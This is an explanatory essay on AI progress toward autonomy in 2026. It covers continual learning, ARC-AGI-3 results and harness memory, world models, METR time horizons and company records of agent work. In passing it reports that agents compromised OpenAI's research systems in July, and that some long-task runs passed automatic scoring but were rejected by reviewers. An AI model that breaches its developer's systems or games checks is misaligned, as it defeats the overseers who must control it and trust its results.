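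Training a model on new material can make it lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents much of it, but that takes a lot of computing for a model that has learned from trillions of tokens. Another approach limits which weights can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught new facts to a language model and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when they let all the weights change, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. When they updated only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

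A model also has to turn an experience into something it can train on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) had a model read a passage, write out what followed from it, and train on what it had written. The model then answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage itself. But its accuracy on earlier passages fell as it trained on new ones. These experiments taught models facts from short texts. What Patel had in mind is much closer to learning to do a job better over six months, which is much harder to test.

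Developers collect records of what agents do and use them to train the next version. This is also learning from experience, but it happens in batches, and people control the training. After an agent makes a mistake, months may pass before a new model has learned from it, and that model won't have learned a particular employer's preferences unless someone included them in the training data.

### The era of experience

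In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued more broadly that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know. They also argued that AI had used up most of the high-quality human data. They expected future agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. These agents would learn from one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, and their rewards would come from the world instead of from a person's opinion of their plan. They would not have to reason in human terms.

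Silver and Sutton's examples include a health agent that follows someone's sleep, exercise and diet for months. If the person wants to get fitter, the reward could combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Because the agent's advice is judged by these measurements, it could discover advice that no expert would have given. They also pointed to AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

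The results of 2026 support half of this. In mathematics, where a program can check the answer, models have gone well beyond what people had written. But the results don't show models learning from a long stream of experience, since a model's weights stay the same after it proves a theorem.

Sutton thinks language models are the wrong place to start. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he estimates that they represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is much more complex than any agent or simulator, so every agent has to work with approximations and keep updating them. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm.

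The published evidence for that algorithm concerns a network's ability to keep learning new tasks. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in a row and found that the networks gradually lost this ability. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Continual backprop prevents this by resetting a few little-used units at each step. Any lifelong learner needs to stay able to learn, but that doesn't by itself show that the network will remember what it has learned.

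### Patel's change of view

Patel's forecast has changed a great deal since his 2025 essay. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

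His diagnosis has changed much less. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, because it "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He also used the example of a video editor in 2025, when he imagined an AI editor that after six months would understand his audience as well as a person would.

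He has changed his view of how the missing ability will arrive. He argues that models have become extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that AI research consists largely of such problems. A laboratory can measure whether a new method trains a model more efficiently without having a deep theory of why. AI that is narrow but excellent at this work could then invent the learning methods that current models lack. On this argument, models still lack continual learning, but that won't delay progress for long.

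Cindy Wu objected on X that improving a measurement requires defining it first, and that turning vague aims into measurements that a system can't game is most of the work. Patel answered that good measurements already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. That answer is fair for abilities that show up quickly, but it works less well for the video editor, because testing whether an agent has learned a job over six months takes six months. Researchers can shorten the job or simulate the employer, but then they have to show that the substitute measures the same thing.

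### Games without instructions

Learning in an unfamiliar environment seemed a good candidate for something recombination can't do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the best-known test of such learning, a collection of small games launched in March 2026. The foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

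Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can also select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do, work out the goal and then reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Most of the 135 games are private, so that developers can't train on them.

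Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody can solve each one, and not that a typical person can solve them all. The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number a middling finisher took. If the person needed h actions on a level and the AI needed a, the AI scores

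(h / a)²

on that level, with a small bonus allowed for beating the person. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%. In a game with five levels, the first level counts for one fifteenth of the total, the second for two fifteenths, and so on. An AI that finished every level with twice as many actions as the person would score 25%. One that equalled the person on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 40%.

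At the launch, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September and 100% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Part of this rise came from a change in what the models could remember.

OpenAI explained the change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move. According to the technology blog Noqta, the model could see that it had moved a purple block, but not the hypothesis behind the move. When the record passed about 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, which held the model's first discoveries about the game. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model condense old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while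 the model produced about a sixth as much output per game.

The AI Village loses information in much the same way, keeping conclusions and actions but not the reasons for them. OpenAI's fix also used summaries, so a summary can work well if it keeps what the agent needs for its next decision.

The foundation now reports results for two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, while a provider adapter preserves its reasoning between moves. The table compares each model's best official score with its score on the standard harness, taken from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

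| Model | Only its own notes | Best official score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The gap is a rare measurement of how much an agent loses by working from notes, and for Gemini it is nearly half the available score. The higher scores required no change to the weights, so a model with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar game at least as efficiently as a typical person who finished it, provided it keeps its train of thought. On 96% of the levels, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person tested.

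Even on a small budget, an agent can achieve a lot just by keeping notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. During play it learned only through its context window and its own files, where it recorded confirmed rules, ideas it had ruled out and reusable scripts. Its best version scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition. The ruled-out ideas may be the most useful part of the notes, because a careless summary tends to lose them. Faisal reports that the winning paper in the competition avoided summaries and instead gave a model its complete history to search with code.

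It is less certain how far these scores reflect a general ability. Developers can generate large numbers of similar games and train on them, as the ARC Prize Foundation believes happened with its earlier puzzles. It noticed that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Greg Kamradt of the foundation replied that this doesn't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. The Witness results also predate GPT-6.

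Even with that doubt, part of the foundation's position from the spring is out of date. It wrote that even the latest reasoning models "show limited ability to cover novel domains", but its own test of learning in unfamiliar games lasted only about six months before GPT-6.2 got a perfect score. A week after that score, on 24 November, Patel too said that people differ from current AI in how quickly they master new video games. He could reply that ordinary video games are longer and faster than the ones in the test. But the score makes it implausible that models which recombine what they know can't learn an unfamiliar environment at all.

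The ARC-AGI-3 games don't test continual learning in Patel's sense, because most take a person only a few minutes and an agent doesn't have to remember one game to play the next. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show that an agent can store long-term memories, an ability for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points.

### Planning with a model of the world

Playing these games efficiently seems to require some idea of what an action will do before taking it. Researchers call whatever makes such predictions a world model. A system with a world model can test several plans internally and carry out the best. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued for years that language models don't have world models and can't learn them from text. He set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and has developed his case against language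 models in many talks since.

1. Planning requires predicting the consequences of actions.
2. Most of what people know about consequences comes from watching and handling things, and little of it is in writing.
3. A language model produces one token after another without looking ahead. If each has a chance e of leaving the range of good answers, an answer of n tokens stays within it with a probability of (1 − e)ⁿ, which soon becomes tiny.
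4. More text and larger models will therefore not produce a system that plans.

To support the second step, LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model, yet the child understands the physical world far better than the model does.

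LeCun's proposed remedy is a system that learns from video by predicting an abstract description of what comes next. When a cup falls on a stone floor, nobody can predict where every splinter will land, so a system that tries to predict each pixel wastes computation. A system that predicts a more abstract description can still predict that there will be a broken cup on the floor. A planner can then search for actions whose predicted results come closest to a goal. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025), from LeCun's group at Meta, trained such a system on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. The trained system could plan how robot arms should move to pick things up and put them down in laboratories that were not in its training data.

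The third step of the argument is the weakest. It assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, but reasoning models check and revise what they have written. There is also direct evidence that predicting sequences can produce an internal model. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could still read the state of nearly every square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board.

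Such models can be much patchier than they seem. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible streets and flyovers. Closing 1% of the streets cut one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, because it had no reliable map for planning detours.

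In their next study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a network learned to predict planets' orbits accurately, as Kepler could. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravity. But the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical formula, which changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems. They also gave orbits and some of the forces to leading language models of the time, which failed to find the law too. Evidently, a system can predict well by combining rules of thumb that don't form a consistent picture, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added two numbers.

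GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 contradicts the strong form of LeCun's conclusion. According to ARC Prize, the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves. It couldn't have retrieved these rules, because the games were private and new. Some harnesses make the same method explicit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes Retrodict, which requires a proposed rule to account for everything recorded so far before the agent makes another move based on it. Tycho, also on the leaderboard, can have a program written to simulate the game, test it for errors and use it to plan. It solved all the public games, although these are easier than the private ones.

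LeCun's narrower claim, that predicting text is not enough, may still be right. Developers also train today's models by reinforcement learning, and many of the models take in images, so their success doesn't show what predicting text alone could achieve. ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out most of what LeCun considers hard. Nothing in its games moves until the player acts, and a few symbols can describe the whole board. No such short description exists for a drink being poured or a shirt being folded, and a system that reasons in written rules may never be the best way to do either task.

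The 2026 results affect Vafa's findings differently because his team tested what networks learn implicitly from prediction, whereas GPT-6 Astra wrote out its rules and revised them as it played. Explicit rules are easier to check, and a wrong one soon leads to extra actions. But a high score on a fixed set of levels can't prove that the rules are right, just as good directions didn't prove that the taxi networks had an accurate map. The foundation could test the rules by blocking a few of the usual routes in its games, as Vafa's team did in Manhattan, and seeing whether the player finds another way.

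## How much agents now do without human help

A person can learn an ARC-AGI-3 game in a few minutes, but a job can take days, and an agent that does well for the first hour may still fail later. To judge how far agents are from general-purpose autonomy, we need to know how long a task they can finish alone. METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's July incident, publishes the most widely used measure of task length.

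### Measuring tasks in human working time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an agent completes 50% of the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the organisation times professionals with about five years' experience on average, who get generally the same instructions and tools as the agents and are asked to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, that is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or how long testers took when checking the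 task.

The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the agent's chance of success, P, on a task that takes a person time t. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The 50% horizon is h, because P is ½ when t equals h. b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and b that best fit the agent's results.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's estimates for the best public models of early 2026, which were about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. A curve through both points has b = ⅔ and gives the other two rows of this table.

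| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 44 seconds | 99% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 96 hours | 20% |

The 80% horizon is so much shorter because success rises only slowly as tasks get shorter. An employer who wants four good results out of five has to give the agent tasks only an eighth as long. The top row is an extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

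The curve is probably this shallow because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or nearly four hours in this example. Metavert reports that the real ratio is between a tenth and a quarter. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time.

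A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to mean how long an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many workers could share them. Connecting a thousand agents could therefore multiply the work they complete without lengthening their time horizon. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

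### From two hours to a working week

In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A year later, METR's Ajeya Cotra reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The margin was so wide because few of the test's tasks were still too hard for the latest models, as METR (2026) had said in January. In May, METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

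On 20 November, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had given only about a one-in-five chance that the horizon would pass 40 hours by the end of the year.

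The growth rate of the time horizons is better established than their length. The times humans need for the new tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 or 92 hours. METR ignores failed human attempts, and counting them would lengthen the horizons by 28–47%. However, METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the work than someone who does it every day.

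Equal steps on the chart don't represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Some successes aren't genuine. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that scoring programs had passed, according to Metavert. This is a particular problem when agents work unaided, because outside a test there may be no reviewer.

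### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent moves a shop's customer records to a new database in 200 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the result. If nobody corrects the errors, the agent's chance of finishing correctly is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. That chance rises if the agent checks its work and repairs some of its errors before they do any damage.

| Errors the agent repairs | Errors left per step | Chance that all 200 steps are right | Steps it can do with a 50% chance of success |
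|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 13% | 69 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 82% | 693 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 98% | 6,931 |

The agent makes the same number of errors in every row. Each improvement in noticing them makes the longest job it can complete ten times longer, which is about the increase METR's trend now shows in a year.

But an agent can repair only the errors it notices. Suppose the shop wanted closed accounts left out, but the agent misunderstood and included them. Its tests won't reveal the mistake, because they check for the wrong result, though a person might notice it at a glance. If the agent misunderstands one job in ten like this, its success rate can't rise above 90%, however carefully it works. Letting several copies vote won't help if they all misunderstand in the same way.

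### Records from the AI companies

The best records of agents doing real work come from companies that use them to develop AI. In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

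OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) two months later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how many tasks agents completed without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Task length seems to matter less. If agents went wrong at a steady rate per hour, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and October's 46% would fall to 21%. The actual rate for tasks twice as long was 35%. Researchers may hand over long tasks only when they expect an agent to succeed,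 which would also narrow the gap between short and long tasks.

These are estimates, and the method has limits. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task succeeded, and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, and that OpenAI still considers people "central to AI development".

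The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks such records discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside two companies with predictions for the same models based on the chart. According to Faisal, Naam's figures for real work are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The predictions are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

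Some of the gap comes from comparing different things. METR times people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows the code might need far less time for the same task. METR also gives its agents complete instructions, whereas a researcher might leave out half the requirements and supply them later, which would count as an intervention. Naam's comparison still shows that an agent with a time horizon of a working week can't replace an employee for a week.

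Google DeepMind's figures are lower than OpenAI's. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code in October, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. These figures don't contradict OpenAI's 46%, because Google DeepMind counted code changes of every size and OpenAI counted research tasks of a certain length. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

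### Rewrites, freelance projects and a robot

The largest jobs on record are rewrites of existing software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from another programming language to Rust. Claude rewrote Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer led most of that project with a team's support and spent about $120,000 on AI. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

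At Bun's pace of nearly 50,000 lines a day, the supervisor can't have read everything closely. One person can still supervise so much code because a rewrite has an unusually good standard to check against. The new program should do what the old one did, and agents can run both and compare the results. Someone had also decided beforehand what the software was for and what it should do. These projects are strong evidence that agents can carry out enormous jobs with little help, but weaker evidence that they could have designed the software.

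Agents do less well when they have to satisfy the people who will maintain the code. The software company Cognition asked maintainers of open-source projects to write criteria for code they would accept. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. A solution's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails an essential one. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says that models struggle to work out what users want, respect unstated limits, and foresee the long-term effects of their changes.

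The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's version. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent passed on only 2.5% of the projects, although the best models could already do software tasks lasting a couple of hours. A long time horizon in software was therefore a poor guide to performance on other work at the time. The 2.5% figure is more than a year old and predates all the models in OpenAI's and METR's latest results.

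General-purpose models are less advanced at physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is impressive for a model that isn't a specialised robot controller, but a household robot that failed this often would need someone nearby, and a real kitchen is less predictable than a simulation.

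### What people still supply

People still choose most of the problems. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by research stage, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. By August, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of that output. We can't tell from this whether agents plan badly or researchers seldom ask them to plan.

METR's new tests suggest that ability is part of the reason. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems that its researchers could use. This requires a sense of which questions matter, which no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, METR graded Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

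People also notice when an agent has gone wrong. In the six months before September, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. A success rate that included these tasks would make the agents look much more independent than they were. A single sentence from a researcher may be enough to correct an agent, but someone has to be watching, or at least check in at the right moment.

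Judging quality is a related weakness. METR had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. An agent that can't recognise a good argument, or a good design for an evaluation, can't improve its work by retrying until the result is good. Self-correction therefore works only where the agent can check its results, as in mathematics, where it can use a proof checker. This helps to explain why models can prove famous conjectures but can't yet reliably design a useful test.

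Humans could stay involved in some decisions long after agents stop needing their help, because humans are held responsible for them. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service on which its training ran, and it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. An agent might have recommended the same thing. But a company's managers answer for such a decision to customers, courts and governments, so they will probably want to make it themselves even when agents have better judgement.

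### Whether the gap closes with scale

One explanation for the remaining gap is that agents have the necessary abilities but are not reliable enough. If so, larger models and more training should close it, perhaps quickly, since catching slightly more errors lets an agent finish much longer jobs. OpenAI's figures fit this view. In seven months, the share of tasks that agents completed unaided doubled for shorter tasks and nearly tripled for longer ones.

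METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that AI may already be speeding up its own development. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. However, the public version lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

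The other explanation is that agents lack an ability that more of the same training won't give them. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which works well when a program can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because evaluating the choice may take years and experts may disagree. If judgement has to be learned from slow and uncertain feedback, getting better at checkable tasks may not improve it much. Continual learning, which Dwarkesh Patel considers the main gap, could be another missing ability.

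The tasks that GPT-5 failed every time suggest that agents need new abilities as well as fewer slips. Those abilities may still be within reach. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about six months after GPT-5, had a horizon roughly five times as long, so it must have succeeded at many tasks that GPT-5 always failed. A seemingly single missing ability may be many smaller ones that training adds gradually. The evidence strongly favours continued rapid progress on work with checkable answers. But there are few tests of judgement and little past data, and Opus 5.5's better grade is only one encouraging result.

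Researchers could learn more by recording why people intervene. If most interventions correct slips that the agent would have recognised as mistakes, the problem is reliability. The agent lacks something other than reliability if people mostly supply a better aim or reject work that it rates as good. OpenAI has the records to attempt this comparison.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, expects the gap to close soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports unanimous agreement among its contributors that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecast relies more on a trend inside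 AI companies than on any record of agents doing ordinary jobs. Naam calculates that "AI 2027" overstated the length of real tasks that agents can do by a factor of more than 100.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. Either of the two explanations is compatible with a short or a long forecast. Someone who thinks agents lack an important ability could still expect rapid progress, as Patel does. Automation could also take until 2040 if only reliability is missing, because a job may include dozens of tasks and an employer needs all of them done well.
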